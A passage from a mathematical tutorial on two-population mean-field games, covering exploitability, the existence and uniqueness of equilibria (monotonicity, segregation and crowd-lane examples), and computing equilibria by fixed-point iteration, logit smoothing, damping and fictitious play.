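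Infinitely many other policies do the same. If members of population 1 leave L with probability a and leave R with probability b, the share in L stays at 0.66 whenever 0.66a = 0.34b. "Always stay" is the case a = b = 0, and "redraw" is the case a = 0.34, b = 0.66. All these policies have zero exploitability when the populations start at (0.66, 0.42). This is why Guo and Laurière state their uniqueness theorem for the distribution flow and add a separate condition for the policy.

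The policies are no longer equivalent if we change the game or the starting distributions. If the populations start at x = y = 0.5, "redraw" brings them to (0.66, 0.42) after one step and is an equilibrium from that start too, since nobody can change where she begins. "Always stay" leaves them at 0.5, with an exploitability of 1.8. Checking a stationary equilibrium here therefore requires the distributions as well as the policies.

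*Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems for algorithms that look for stationary equilibria, assumes that every policy has exactly one stationary distribution and measures the policy's exploitability against it. Under "always stay", every distribution is stationary, so exploitability has no single value under this definition. In one of the *Bench-MFG* games, agents choose to stay or switch, but with probability 0.1 they instead land in a random place, with even odds. If we add this rule to our game, "always stay" has only one stationary pair, x = y = 0.5, and the policy's exploitability is 1.62. The equilibrium shares are still 0.66 and 0.42, but agents now have to aim for L with probabilities of about 0.68 and 0.41 to offset the random moves.

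A small cost of moving has the opposite effect. If each move costs 0.01, "always stay" is still an equilibrium at (0.66, 0.42), because both places give the same payoff and an agent gains nothing by moving. "Redraw" produces the same shares but has an exploitability of about 0.09, because an agent could avoid the moving costs by always staying.

### How to read a small exploitability

Algorithms seldom reach an exploitability of exactly zero, so we usually have to judge whether a value such as 0.1 is small. Exploitability is an average gain over an agent's whole future, so it depends on the discount factor γ. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns it into a gain per period. With γ = 0.9, the proposal x = y = 0.5 has an exploitability of 1.8, or 0.18 per period. With γ = 0.99, the same behaviour has an exploitability of 19.8, but the gain per period rises only to 0.198.

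Exploitability also has to be compared with the size of the payoffs. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) reports the exploitability of learned policies for two opposing teams, Blue and Red. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it was 0.002 for Blue and 0.004 for Red, against an equilibrium payoff of −0.331, so about one per cent or less. In a battlefield game, it was 4.7 for Blue and 26.1 for Red, against a payoff of 76.26, so about a third for Red. The training losses had settled in the battlefield game too, so learning can stabilise without reaching an equilibrium, and that game may not even have one.

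*Who Restores the Peg?* (Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) divides each population's possible gain from deviating by the absolute value of what its agents already get. The paper models a market for stablecoins, which are digital currencies meant to be worth one dollar. Its two populations are retail traders, who only trade on exchanges, and arbitrageurs, who can also exchange coins for dollars with the issuer. For arbitrageurs, the relative gain was about 0.01 per cent in calm markets, 0.1 per cent while the coin was losing its peg, and a few per cent during the recovery. The paper describes the deviator as a population that re-optimises, but it holds the market's path fixed while that happens, so the result is the gain of a single trader.

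Dividing the possible gain by the payoff removes the units, but the result then changes when a constant is added to every payoff. In the two-place game at x = y = 0.5, population 1 gets −0.5 on average and could gain 1.8, or 360 per cent. If both places paid population 1 one more unit per period, nobody's incentives would change, but population 1 would get 9.5 on average and the same gain would be 19 per cent. It is therefore worth reporting both the gain and the payoff.

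An average can also be small when a few agents have large gains. When everyone stays put at x = y = 0.5, population 1's average gain of 1.8 combines 3.6 for those in R with 0 for those in L. If they instead redrew their places with even odds, every member could gain 1.8. Papers also combine the populations differently. Perolat and colleagues add the populations' gains, whereas *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) averages over all players, so larger populations count for more. If population 1 made up a tenth of all agents, its 1.8 would add only 0.18 to that average. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) reports the largest gain of any agent. All three measures are zero at an equilibrium, but a small average does not imply a small maximum.

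So far we have assumed that step 2 finds the true best response. In large games, researchers often train a learning algorithm to find a profitable deviation, and if it misses the best one, the reported exploitability is too low. Suppose that, against our stay-put proposal, the algorithm learned only to leave R with probability 0.1 per period and to stay in L once there. The estimated gain would be 0.95 instead of 1.8. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) reduces this risk by training three deviating policies with different methods and keeping the best result, but still calls its estimate a lower bound. Apart from sampling error, a large estimate shows that the policies are not in equilibrium, but a small estimate from a weak search is little evidence that they are.

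A very small exploitability, even when computed exactly, does not show that the distributions are close to those of an equilibrium. Cheng and Jaimungal point out that, without strong assumptions, an approximate equilibrium need not be near any exact one, even if there is only one. For example, if all payoffs in the two-place game are divided by 100 and everyone receives a further 10 per period wherever they are, the equilibrium is still (0.66, 0.42). At x = y = 0.5 with everyone staying put, the exploitability is then 0.018, compared with a total payoff of about 100, but 16 per cent of population 1 is in the wrong place. Agents have almost no reason to move because the two places give nearly the same payoff.

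If we want to know how agents will be distributed, we therefore also need the distance to the equilibrium, which *A Variational Inequality Approach* reports as a separate measure. We can compute this distance only when we already know the equilibrium. If we only want to know whether agents would be content with their policies, exploitability is the right measure. For one population, *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that exploitability also bounds, up to an arbitrarily small error, how much a player could gain by changing policy in a large enough finite game.

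Exploitability is least informative when agents want to do what others do. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (2024) notes that a deviator in such coordination games usually has little to gain, so exploitability falls less clearly as agents learn. These games may also have several equilibria, all with an exploitability of zero. In one game studied by Magnino and colleagues, agents on a line are drawn to two beach bars and, more strongly, to crowds. The game has two equilibria, with the crowd at one bar or the other, and two of the algorithms they tested ended up at different ones. They therefore recommend showing the distribution and the policy alongside the exploitability.

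## Does an equilibrium exist, and is it the only one?

The two-place game of the previous section has exactly one pair of equilibrium shares. Other games have several, and a few have none. With finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium exists whenever the rewards r^j and the transition rules P^j are continuous in the distributions z_1 and z_2. Uniqueness requires much stronger assumptions, which often fail when the populations respond mainly to each other.

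### A pair of flows that reproduces itself

An agent may have several best responses to the same forecast, so one forecast can lead to many pairs of flows. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem deals with maps of this kind, which assign to each point of a set M a whole subset of M. Some point belongs to its own subset if

- M is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex (it contains every weighted average of two of its points);
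- every assigned subset is non-empty and convex;
- the map has a closed graph, meaning that if points w_n approach w, and points y_n from their subsets approach y, then y belongs to the subset of w.

For a game with a last step, let M be the set of all pairs of flows that start from the given distributions z_{1,0} and z_{2,0}. A flow is a finite list of non-negative shares that sum to one at each time. Averages and limits of such lists have the same properties, so M is convex and closed.

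Now take any pair z = (z_1, z_2) in M as the forecast, and evaluate r^j and P^j at it. An agent of population j then faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Let π^j be one of her best responses, and let y_{j,t}(x) be the probability that she is in state x at time t if she uses it. These probabilities start from z_{j,0} and satisfy

y_{j,t+1}(x′) = Σ_x Σ_a y_{j,t}(x) π^j_t(a | x) P^j(x′ | x, a, z_{1,t}, z_{2,t}).

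This is the forward equation with the forecast z in place of y inside P^j. Let Φ(z) be the set of all pairs (y_1, y_2) that arise in this way. If z belongs to Φ(z), setting y = z turns the equation into the consistency condition, so z and the best responses that produce it form an equilibrium.

Φ(z) is never empty, because an agent with finitely many actions always has a best one. It is also convex. Let η_t(x, a) = y_t(x) π_t(a | x) be the share of agents who are in state x and take action a at time t. Once the forecast fixes r^j and P^j, the expected reward and the forward equation are both linear in these shares, so any weighted average of two optimal lists of shares is also optimal. For example, if half of a population follows one best response and half follows another, everyone behaves optimally, and the resulting flow is the average of the two.

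The average of two optimal policies may not be optimal. Suppose that an agent first goes to A or B and then either works, which earns 1, or rests, which earns 0. "Go to A, work in A, rest in B" earns 1, and so does "go to B, work in B, rest in A". If we average their probabilities state by state, she goes to each place with probability ½ and then works with probability ½, so she earns 0.5 on average. This is why Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, apply the fixed-point theorem to distributions instead of policies. If we require the best action in every state, visited or not, the average of two optimal policies is also optimal, because it mixes only equally good actions.

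Φ has a closed graph because P^j and r^j are continuous. Suppose that forecasts z^n converge to z, and that flows y^n in Φ(z^n) converge to y. Choose best responses π^n that produce the y^n. A policy is a finite list of probabilities, so some subsequence of the π^n converges to a policy π. Because P^j is continuous, the flows that π^n produces under z^n converge along this subsequence to those that π produces under z, so π produces y. Expected rewards also converge, because r^j is continuous. No policy does better than π^n against z^n, so none does better than π against z. Hence y belongs to Φ(z), and Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium.

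Best responses may still jump. In the motorway example, the best response falls from 1 to 0 as the forecast passes 0.625, but at 0.625 every share from 0 to 1 is a best response. Without the intermediate shares, the example would have no equilibrium.

Doncel and colleagues give the argument for one population, mainly in continuous time. Jeloka and colleagues give it for any number of populations, but with transitions that do not depend on the distributions. Combining the two requires no new idea, because Φ(z) consists of one set for each population. The proof also extends to games without a last step if agents discount the future, but M then contains infinite lists, so we need a more general version of the theorem.

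### A game without an equilibrium

Doncel and colleagues show with an example that the result can fail when rewards are discontinuous. All agents start in state 1. Action a does nothing, and action b moves an agent to state 2 at rate 1. Playing b gives a reward of 1 per unit of time while at most half of the population is in state 2, and −1 once more than half is there.

No forecast of the share in state 2 comes true when agents act on it. If they expect the share never to pass one half, they all play b forever, and it passes one half at time ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If they expect it to pass one half at that time, they all stop playing b then, and the share stays at exactly one half. But b is still worth playing at that share, so they should have continued.

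If the reward for b instead fell continuously from 1 to −1 as the share rose, it would be zero at some share in between. Agents would play b until the share reached that level and then have no reason to continue, so an equilibrium would exist.

In continuous time, Doncel and colleagues also assume that transition rates change at a bounded rate as the distribution changes, because otherwise the equation for the population's movement may have several solutions or none. In discrete time, continuity of P^j is enough, because the forward equation gives the next distribution directly.

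### Why a population must be able to split

Suppose the members of two populations each choose once between places L and R. A member of population 1 earns z_2(s) in place s, so she wants to be where population 2 is. A member of population 2 earns −z_1(s), so she wants to avoid population 1.

If all members of a population have to make the same choice, none of the four possible outcomes is an equilibrium. When both populations are in the same place, members of population 2 want to leave. When they are in different places, members of population 1 want to follow.

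If agents may randomise, it is an equilibrium for each to choose L with probability ½, because both places then give the same payoff. Kakutani's theorem does not apply to the game without randomisation, since four isolated points do not form a convex set. Cardaliaguet notes that equilibria without randomisation seldom exist in finite one-shot games either.

As on the motorway, half of each population can go to L without any agent choosing at random. But a policy is the same for every member in the same state, so it can only represent an even split as a probability of ½. When agents start in different states, a deterministic policy may be enough, such as "always stay" at the shares (0.66, 0.42) in the previous section.

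### One equilibrium or three

The number of equilibria depends on how strongly the populations affect each other. Consider another one-shot choice between L and R, in which a member of population i who chooses place s earns

−α z_i(s) + β z_k(s),

where k is the other population. The number α > 0 measures how much agents dislike their own crowd. If β is positive they like the other population, and if it is negative they dislike it. Let x and y be the shares of populations 1 and 2 in L. For population 1, L pays more than R by

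−α(2x − 1) + β(2y − 1),

and for population 2 we swap x and y. The even split x = y = ½ makes both differences zero, so it is always an equilibrium.

When α = 1 and β = 0.5, the even split is the only equilibrium. Suppose x is above ½ and at least as far from ½ as y is. The first term is then larger in absolute value than the second, so population 1 gets a lower payoff from L than from R. Its members in L would therefore move to R, so this is not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out the other cases.

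With β = 2 there are three equilibria: both populations in L, both in R, and both split evenly. If both are in L, an agent earns −1 + 2 = 1 there and would earn 0 in R, so nobody moves. The same is true if both are in R. If population 1 is entirely in L, an agent in population 2 earns at least 1 in L and at most 0 in R, so population 2 is in L as well. If both populations use both places, then 2x − 1 = 2(2y − 1) and 2y − 1 = 2(2x − 1), which only the even split satisfies.

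With β = −2, the populations can separate in two ways, with population 1 in L and population 2 in R, or the reverse. This follows from the case β = 2, because swapping the labels L and R for population 2 alone turns the incentives for β = −2 into those for β = 2.

| β (with α = 1) | Equilibrium shares (x, y) | Payoff of every agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (½, ½) | −0.25 |
| 2 | (½, ½) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 1 |
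| −2 | (½, ½) | −1.5 |
| −2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −1 |

For β = 2 and β = −2, everybody is worse off at the even split than at the other equilibria, but no agent gains by moving on her own, because both places give her the same payoff. The number of equilibria changes when |β| = |α|. At β = α, any split with x = y is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many.

### Monotonicity

The example suggests that an equilibrium is unique if additional agents in a place make it less attractive. Lasry and Lions made this precise for one population with their monotonicity condition, which extends to two. Suppose that rewards have the form

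r^j(x, a, z_1, z_2) = b^j(x, a) + f^j(x, z_1, z_2),

as in the predator-prey example earlier, that transitions do not depend on the distributions, and that both populations have the same discount factor γ. Rewards are strictly monotone if there are positive weights λ_1 and λ_2 such that

Σ_j λ_j Σ_x [f^j(x, z) − f^j(x, z′)] [z_j(x) − z′_j(x)] < 0

for any two different pairs of distributions z and z′. States that gain agents must become less attractive relative to states that lose them, on average over states and populations.

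Strict monotonicity rules out two equilibria with the same starting distributions. Suppose that (π, z) and (π′, z′) are both equilibria. Each policy is a best response to its own flows, so

J^j(π^j, z) ≥ J^j(π′^j, z) and J^j(π′^j, z′) ≥ J^j(π^j, z′).

Adding these and rearranging gives

[J^j(π^j, z) − J^j(π^j, z′)] − [J^j(π′^j, z) − J^j(π′^j, z′)] ≥ 0.

An agent who uses π^j is in state x at time t with probability z_{j,t}(x), whatever the others do, because transitions do not depend on the distributions. Similarly, π′^j leads to the probabilities z′_{j,t}(x). The private rewards b^j cancel within each bracket, which leaves

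Σ_t γ^t Σ_x [f^j(x, z_t) − f^j(x, z′_t)] [z_{j,t}(x) − z′_{j,t}(x)] ≥ 0.

We multiply by λ_j and add over the two populations. By strict monotonicity, every time step at which the flows differ contributes a negative number to the sum, and every other step contributes zero. The sum can be non-negative only if the flows never differ, so z = z′.

The proof does not use how the equilibrium arises or how agents find it. It also does not determine which policies produce the flows, and the previous section gave an example in which infinitely many policies do.

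Each of the argument's assumptions matters. If transitions depend on the distributions, an agent who uses π′^j against z does not follow the flow z′_j, and the argument fails. In the computer-security example, the transitions alone produced two pairs of constant distributions for a single pair of policies.

The two populations' terms have weights λ_1 γ_1^t and λ_2 γ_2^t. If the discount factors differ, the ratio of these weights changes over time, and the inequality would have to hold for every ratio that occurs.

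Stationary equilibria need not be unique under strict monotonicity either, because they may have different starting distributions. The two-place game of the previous section satisfies this condition. Suppose that moving between its two places costs 0.9. An agent who moves to a place whose payoff is D higher per period gains a total of 9D from the next period onwards, so she stays put if D is at most 0.1. At shares of 0.62 and 0.42, the payoffs of the two places differ by 0.08 for population 1 and 0.04 for population 2. Nobody moves, so these shares form a stationary equilibrium, as do the shares (0.66, 0.42). But there is still only one equilibrium flow from any given starting distribution.

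### How strong may the cross-effects be?

In the game with α and β, let d_1 and d_2 be the changes in the two populations' shares in L. With equal weights, the monotonicity sum is

2[−α(d_1² + d_2²) + 2β d_1 d_2].

This is negative for all changes exactly when |α| > |β|, which is also when the even split is the only equilibrium.

For hunters and hunted, the cross-effects have opposite signs. If hunters gather in L, the hunted prefer R, and then the hunters want to follow. Suppose hunters earn −α z_1(s) + β z_2(s) and the hunted earn −α z_2(s) − β z_1(s). The terms with d_1 d_2 then cancel, and the sum is −2α(d_1² + d_2²) however large β is, so the even split is the only equilibrium. The cross terms cancel in the same way in the predator-prey model of Perolat and colleagues, where c^{ik} = −c^{ki}.

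The game of matching and avoiding is the case α = 0. The sum is then always zero, so strict monotonicity fails, yet the equilibrium is unique. Strict monotonicity is therefore sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

More generally, let population i have its own coefficients α_i and β_i. If we may choose the weights, the condition becomes

α_1 > 0, α_2 > 0 and α_1 α_2 > β_1 β_2.

Bardi and Fischer (2017) derive this condition in continuous time, in terms of costs, in *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games*. It has the same form as the turnpike condition of Ghattassi and colleagues but does not rely on random movement.

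With α_1 = α_2 = 1, β_1 = 2 and β_2 = 0.4, the product of the cross-effects is 0.8 and the equilibrium is unique, even though population 1 cares twice as much about the other population as about its own. Equal weights would not establish this, because the sum is then positive for some changes. Bardi and Fischer say that being able to choose the weights slightly improves on an earlier uniqueness theorem by Cirant for stationary equilibria.

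Bardi and Cirant (2019), in *Uniqueness of solutions in mean field games with several populations*, summarize both results as requiring that agents be averse to crowds of their own population and that this effect outweigh the effect of the other populations. This is a good guide when the cross-effects have the same sign. When they have opposite signs, β_1 β_2 is negative, so the condition holds however strong the cross-effects are, as long as each population is averse to its own crowd.

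Bardi and Fischer also construct games with several equilibria. Agents move along a line with random disturbances, and each population starts with an average position of zero. In one type of game, agents do better further to the right when both averages are positive, and further to the left when both are negative. If everybody moves right at full speed, both averages become positive, so moving right is each agent's best choice. Moving left at full speed is an equilibrium for the same reason. In another type, agents follow their own population and avoid the other, so in equilibrium the first population goes left and the second right, or the reverse.

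In the linear version of these games, the examples of several equilibria cover only cases in which own-crowd aversion is absent or agents like to imitate their own population. Bardi and Fischer point out that this leaves a wider gap between their conditions for uniqueness and for several equilibria than with one population. Games in the gap can still have several equilibria. For example, the one-shot game with α = 1 and β = 2 has three despite own-crowd aversion, because the cross-effects are strong.

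### Short games

Two populations that interact strongly can still have a unique equilibrium if the game is short. Bardi and Cirant prove this for any number of populations that move within a bounded region. They don't assume monotonicity, but they do assume that costs change at a bounded rate as the distributions change and that the best velocity responds to incentives without jumps. Under the same assumptions, the equilibrium is also unique if the distributions affect costs weakly or if the best velocity responds weakly to incentives.

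Over a short time horizon, a difference between two forecasts leads to a small difference in costs and a smaller difference in behaviour. The behaviour has little time to change the distributions, so two different forecasts cannot both be correct. Strong regularisation has a similar effect in discrete time, where a contraction argument can prove that an equilibrium exists and is unique.

Without the condition on jumps, a game can have several equilibria however short it is. This happens in the main examples of Bardi and Fischer, where an agent switches from full speed left to full speed right as soon as the incentive changes sign. Choices also jump in the one-shot game with β = 2, where a tiny advantage of L is enough to send everybody to L.

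### Segregated neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how two groups choose where to live when people move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even mild preferences tended to produce complete segregation. Achdou, Bardi and Cirant (2016), in *Mean Field Games models of segregation*, turn his model into a mean-field game. Let s_k(x) be population k's share of all residents near x, and let a_k be the lowest share its members accept without discomfort. A member who lives at x pays

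max(a_k − s_k(x), 0).

Achdou and colleagues add a small term to the denominator of s_k, so that living in an almost empty neighbourhood is uncomfortable too.

In the one-shot version, a pair of distributions is an equilibrium if each population lives only in places where its cost is lowest. Uniform distributions satisfy this for any thresholds, because every place is the same. Fully separated distributions also satisfy it for a wide range of thresholds. If the populations live in two districts that are far enough apart and not too thinly populated, each agent's neighbours all belong to her own population, so her cost is zero. The districts can be in many positions, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

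When both thresholds are 0.7, every household incurs a penalty of about 0.2 in the uniform equilibrium and none in a segregated one, but no household can bring about segregation by moving alone. When both are 0.3, every household is content in either equilibrium, so segregation can persist even if nobody wants it.

The monotonicity condition fails here because a place's appeal to an agent rises instead of falling as more of her own population move there, at least until her threshold is reached or overcrowding sets in.

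In the dynamic version, agents are penalized for moving and are subject to random noise. Achdou and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and compute examples numerically. On an interval of length one, with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4, they found separated populations when the noise was low, with the higher-threshold population concentrated in a smaller area. They measure overlap by the integral of m_1 m_2, which is 1 for uniform distributions. It fell from 0.09 to less than 10⁻⁹ as the noise parameter ν fell from 0.05 to 0.0005. When ν was above about 0.1, only the uniform distribution remained.

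These runs started with the populations in opposite halves, so they show that segregation can last under mild preferences, but not that it develops from a mixed start. A two-dimensional simulation with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 is more informative on this point, since the populations initially overlapped in one corner of a city. The less tolerant population left, while the more tolerant one stayed.

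### Patterns that appear as noise falls

Cirant and Verzini (2015), in *Bifurcation and segregation in quadratic two-populations Mean Field Games systems*, study a simpler model in which agents care only about avoiding the other population. The uniform equilibrium always exists. As the noise falls, other equilibria branch off from it.

On an interval of length one, suppose that an agent's running cost is half the square of her speed plus the density of the other population where she is. Random disturbances of strength σ push her about. Applied to this case, the results of Cirant and Verzini give a new pattern whenever σ²/2 falls below

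1/(πk) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The first pattern appears when σ²/2 falls to about 0.32 and has one population concentrated on the left and the other on the right. The second appears at about 0.16 and has one population in the middle and the other at both ends. Each later pattern has one more peak or trough. When σ²/2 is 0.1, there are at least four equilibria, the uniform one and one for each of the first three patterns. The number of equilibria grows without limit as the noise vanishes. Cirant and Verzini prove that the populations separate completely along each of these branches.

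### Lanes in a crowd

Pedestrians walking in opposite directions along a corridor often sort themselves into lanes, and the game with β < 0 is a simple model of this. Let L and R be the two sides of the corridor, and suppose a walker in population i who chooses side s loses z_i(s) + λ z_k(s), so people walking towards her get in her way λ times as much as people walking with her.

If λ is less than one, the only equilibrium is an even mixture on both sides. If λ is greater than one, the even mixture is still an equilibrium, but there are also two equilibria with lanes, one for each way of assigning the populations to sides. With λ = 1.5, everybody loses 1 with lanes and 1.25 in the even mixture. The crowd model of Lachapelle and Wolfram, with its crowding cost m_1 + λ m_2, satisfies the monotonicity condition under the same restriction λ < 1.

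Sadeghi Arjmand and Mazanti (2021) model crowds in more detail in *Multi-population minimal-time mean field games*. Each agent wants to reach a target as quickly as possible, and nearby people reduce her maximum speed. The paper mentions two groups that start at opposite ends of a corridor and suggests giving members of other populations a weight above one. It proves that an equilibrium exists if speeds are continuous in the distributions, change at a bounded rate with position, and stay between two positive limits.

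Proving that an equilibrium exists does not show whether lanes form. Monotonicity does not help rule out other patterns either, because the populations interact through their movement rather than their rewards.

### Choosing among several equilibria

The definition treats all equilibria alike, and no general theory selects one of them. Several partial answers are available.

Requiring stability rules out some equilibria, such as the even split in the game with α = 1 and β = 2. If 51 per cent of each population is in L, the payoff is 0.51 in L and 0.49 in R, so agents have a reason to move to L, which increases its advantage. Stability does not help to choose between L and R, and neither does comparing payoffs, since everyone gets 1 in both cases.

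The starting distributions may determine which stationary pattern the two populations reach. In simulations by Achdou and colleagues, changing the starting distributions could lead to a different pattern, including ones with several alternating districts. This fits the local turnpike theorem, which also depends on where the populations start.

Several equilibria may start from the same distributions. Achdou and colleagues computed equilibria for a game of this kind with thresholds of 0.7. The populations stayed in separate districts for most of the game at low noise, but kept swapping sides at higher noise. Achdou and colleagues expect that the higher-noise game also has a nearly constant equilibrium that their numerical method did not select. Finding one equilibrium numerically is therefore weak evidence that agents would follow it.

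For some games, we can rank equilibria by a single function, called a potential. Its derivative with respect to z_i(s) is the payoff of population i in place s, so its maxima are equilibria. In the game with α and β, the potential is

−(α/2) Σ_s [z_1(s)² + z_2(s)²] + β Σ_s z_1(s) z_2(s).

With β = 2, the potential is 0.5 at the even split and 1 when both populations are in the same place. With β = −2, it is −1.5 at the even split and −1 when the populations separate. Choosing the equilibrium with the highest potential therefore rules out the even split in both games. The game between hunters and hunted has no potential, because one exists only if z_2 affects population 1's payoff in the same way that z_1 affects population 2's, and here the two effects have opposite signs.

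Cirant and Verzini use the same idea when the cost of meeting the other population is proportional to its density. They minimise an energy that penalises uneven densities and overlap, with more weight on overlap when noise is low. In the example above, the minimiser is not uniform when σ²/2 ≤ 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16, and the populations separate completely as the noise vanishes. Minimising the energy is one reason to single out the segregated equilibrium, but selfish agents do not minimise it, so they need not reach that equilibrium.

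Another way to choose among several equilibria is to check which ones are limits of equilibria in large finite games. Adding a shock that hits everybody can also help. Bardi and Fischer cite Tchuendom's example of a one-population game in which such a shock reduces several equilibria to one.

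## How can an equilibrium be computed?

The two equilibrium conditions suggest a procedure. For a stationary equilibrium, it runs as follows:

1. Guess a pair of distributions, z_1 and z_2.
2. Hold both fixed and find a best response for each population.
3. Move each population one step forward under its best response.
4. Use the two new distributions as the next guess, and repeat until they stop changing.

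If the distributions stop changing between iterations, we have found an equilibrium. For an equilibrium that changes over time, the guess is a pair of flows, and step 3 runs the forward equations through all periods. However, the distributions may never stop changing between iterations, as in the motorway example.

### A condition for convergence

Ghosh and Aggarwal give a condition under which the loop works. They measure the distance between two distributions by the least work that turns one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. The distance between two policies is the largest such distance between their action probabilities in any state. Three constants then describe the game:

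- d1 limits how strongly best responses react to the forecast. If the forecast changes by δ, each population's best response changes by at most d1·δ.
- d2 limits how strongly the next distributions react to the policies. If the policies change by at most δ and the current distributions stay the same, the next distributions change by at most d2·δ.
- d3 limits how strongly the next distributions react to the current ones. If the current distributions change by δ and the policies stay the same, the next distributions change by at most d3·δ.

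The theorem states that a stationary equilibrium exists if d1·d2 + d3 < 1. To prove it, take two guesses z and z′ with best responses π and π′, and write F(π, z) for the distributions one step later. By the triangle inequality,

dist(F(π, z), F(π′, z′)) ≤ dist(F(π, z), F(π′, z)) + dist(F(π′, z), F(π′, z′)).

On the right, the first distance compares two policies at the same distributions, so it is at most d2 times the distance between π and π′, which is at most d1·dist(z, z′). The other distance compares two distributions under the same policies, so it is at most d3·dist(z, z′). Together,

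dist(F(π, z), F(π′, z′)) ≤ (d1·d2 + d3) dist(z, z′).

One round of the loop therefore brings any two guesses closer together by a fixed factor, which makes it a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeating it leads there from any start. The proof that there is exactly one equilibrium therefore also shows that the loop converges to it. If d1·d2 + d3 = 0.9, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks a hundredfold in at most 44 rounds.

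### Where the assumptions fail

With finitely many actions, the constant d1 usually does not exist. Suppose that an agent always picks a single best action in each state. She then has finitely many possible policies, and any two differ by at least some fixed distance D. If d1 existed, any two forecasts closer than D/d1 would have the same best response. We can move between any two forecasts in steps shorter than that, so all forecasts would have the same best response, and the crowd would never change what an agent wants to do. The assumption that d1 exists is more plausible when actions form a continuum and, for example, the reward is quadratic in the action, a case that Ghosh and Aggarwal mention.

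The two-place game that we checked by hand shows what goes wrong. With shares x and y of the two populations in L, place L pays more than R by

- 0.9 − 2x + y for population 1, and
- 1.5 − 2y − x for population 2.

If we guess (0, 0), both differences are positive, so everyone goes to L and the next guess is (1, 1). At (1, 1) the differences are −0.1 and −1.5, so everyone goes to R and the guess returns to (0, 0). If we start from (1, 0) instead, the loop alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every guess that leaves no agent indifferent leads to one of these two cycles, and neither includes the equilibrium at (0.66, 0.42).

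The constant d3 causes a separate problem. Ghosh and Aggarwal require it to hold for every policy, including "always stay". Under that policy the distributions don't change, so d3 is at least 1 and the theorem does not apply to any game where agents can stay where they are. The proof uses d3 only for best responses, so it is enough to require the condition for those policies. In the two-place game, a best response sends an agent to the same place wherever she is now. The next distributions therefore do not depend on the current ones, so d3 is zero for best responses and the loop fails only because of d1.

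Their formula for d3 in finite games is also wrong. It is proportional to the rate at which transition probabilities change with the distributions. In the two-place game that rate is zero, so the formula gives d3 = 0, although "always stay" gives 1. The formula omits the effect of where agents are now on the next distribution, which also depends on the rule by which they move.

### Smoothing the best response

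We can remove the jumps by letting agents respond gradually. Under a logit rule, an agent goes to L with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ)),

where g is the amount by which L pays more per period and τ > 0 is the temperature. At a high temperature she chooses almost at random, and at a temperature near zero she almost always takes the better place.

With temperature 1, the loop for the two-place game settles near (0.565, 0.489). This is an equilibrium of a different game, in which agents respond imperfectly, and it lies some way from (0.66, 0.42). Lower temperatures bring the resting point closer, but the loop then stops converging:

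| Temperature | Resting point | Exploitability in the original game | Does the loop converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.565, 0.489) | 1.21 | Yes |
| 0.56 | (0.589, 0.479) | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.1 | (0.641, 0.441) | 0.28 | No |

If the guess changes by (a, b), the two payoff differences change by −2a + b and −a − 2b. The squares of these changes add up to 5(a² + b²), so the differences move √5 times as far as the guess. The logit probability changes by at most 1/(4τ) per unit of g, so one round multiplies distances by at most √5/(4τ). This factor is below 1, and repeated rounds therefore converge, when τ is above √5/4, or about 0.56. The bound is almost exact, since the shares spiral away from the resting point when τ is below about 0.55.

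The logit rule is the best response in a regularised game, where each agent receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of her action probabilities. Entropy is largest when all her actions are equally likely. In general, the rule applies to the long-run value of each action, which includes future rewards. In the two-place game, her choice affects only the next period's payoff, which she discounts by 0.9, so λ = 0.9τ.

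The regularised equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Light gives a standard bound of λ ln(A)/(1 − γ) on what an agent could gain by switching to an exact best response, where A is the largest number of actions in any state. At temperature λ = 1, the bound is 6.2. The actual average gains are 1.0 for population 1 and 0.2 for population 2, so the bound holds but is loose.

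### Averaging over rounds

Another remedy is to move only part of the way towards the response. If η is the update rate, the new guess is (1 − η) times the old guess plus η times the response. Guo and Laurière prove when this works for a smoothed response Φ. Let G(z) = z − Φ(z) be the mismatch between a guess and the response to it, and suppose that for any two guesses

- ⟨G(z) − G(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ m |z − z′|² for some m > 0, and
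- |G(z) − G(z′)| ≤ M |z − z′|.

The new squared distance is then at most 1 − 2ηm + η²M² times the old one. This factor is below 1 whenever η < 2m/M², so a small enough update rate makes the loop a contraction. In the two-place game at temperature 0.1, we can take m = 0.7 and M = 6.6, so an update rate of 0.03 is small enough. At this rate, the loop that failed in the table converges to (0.641, 0.441).

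Damping corrects overshooting, but it doesn't help when agents prefer the actions that others choose. Guo and Laurière give an example with two actions, each of which pays β times the share of agents who choose it. The even split is a fixed point of the logit response. If β > 2τ, the response to a slight majority for one action is a larger majority, so an update at any positive rate moves the guess further from the even split. Light adds that no single update rate works for all games, because for any given rate, the iteration fails to converge in a two-state game with a strong enough tendency to overshoot.

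Fictitious play lets the update rate fall over time. In round k, agents respond to the average of all earlier responses, and the new response enters the average with weight 1/k. Starting from (0, 0) in the two-place game, without any smoothing and with indifferent agents going to L, the averages are

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 in L | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.667 |
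| Population 2 in L | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.417 |

The best responses never converge, because in every round each population goes entirely to L or entirely to R. Only the average approaches the equilibrium. To obtain a policy, we use the averages to compute the share of agents in each state who take each action. If transitions depend on the distributions, that policy may not exactly reproduce the averaged flows, as Guo and Laurière point out.

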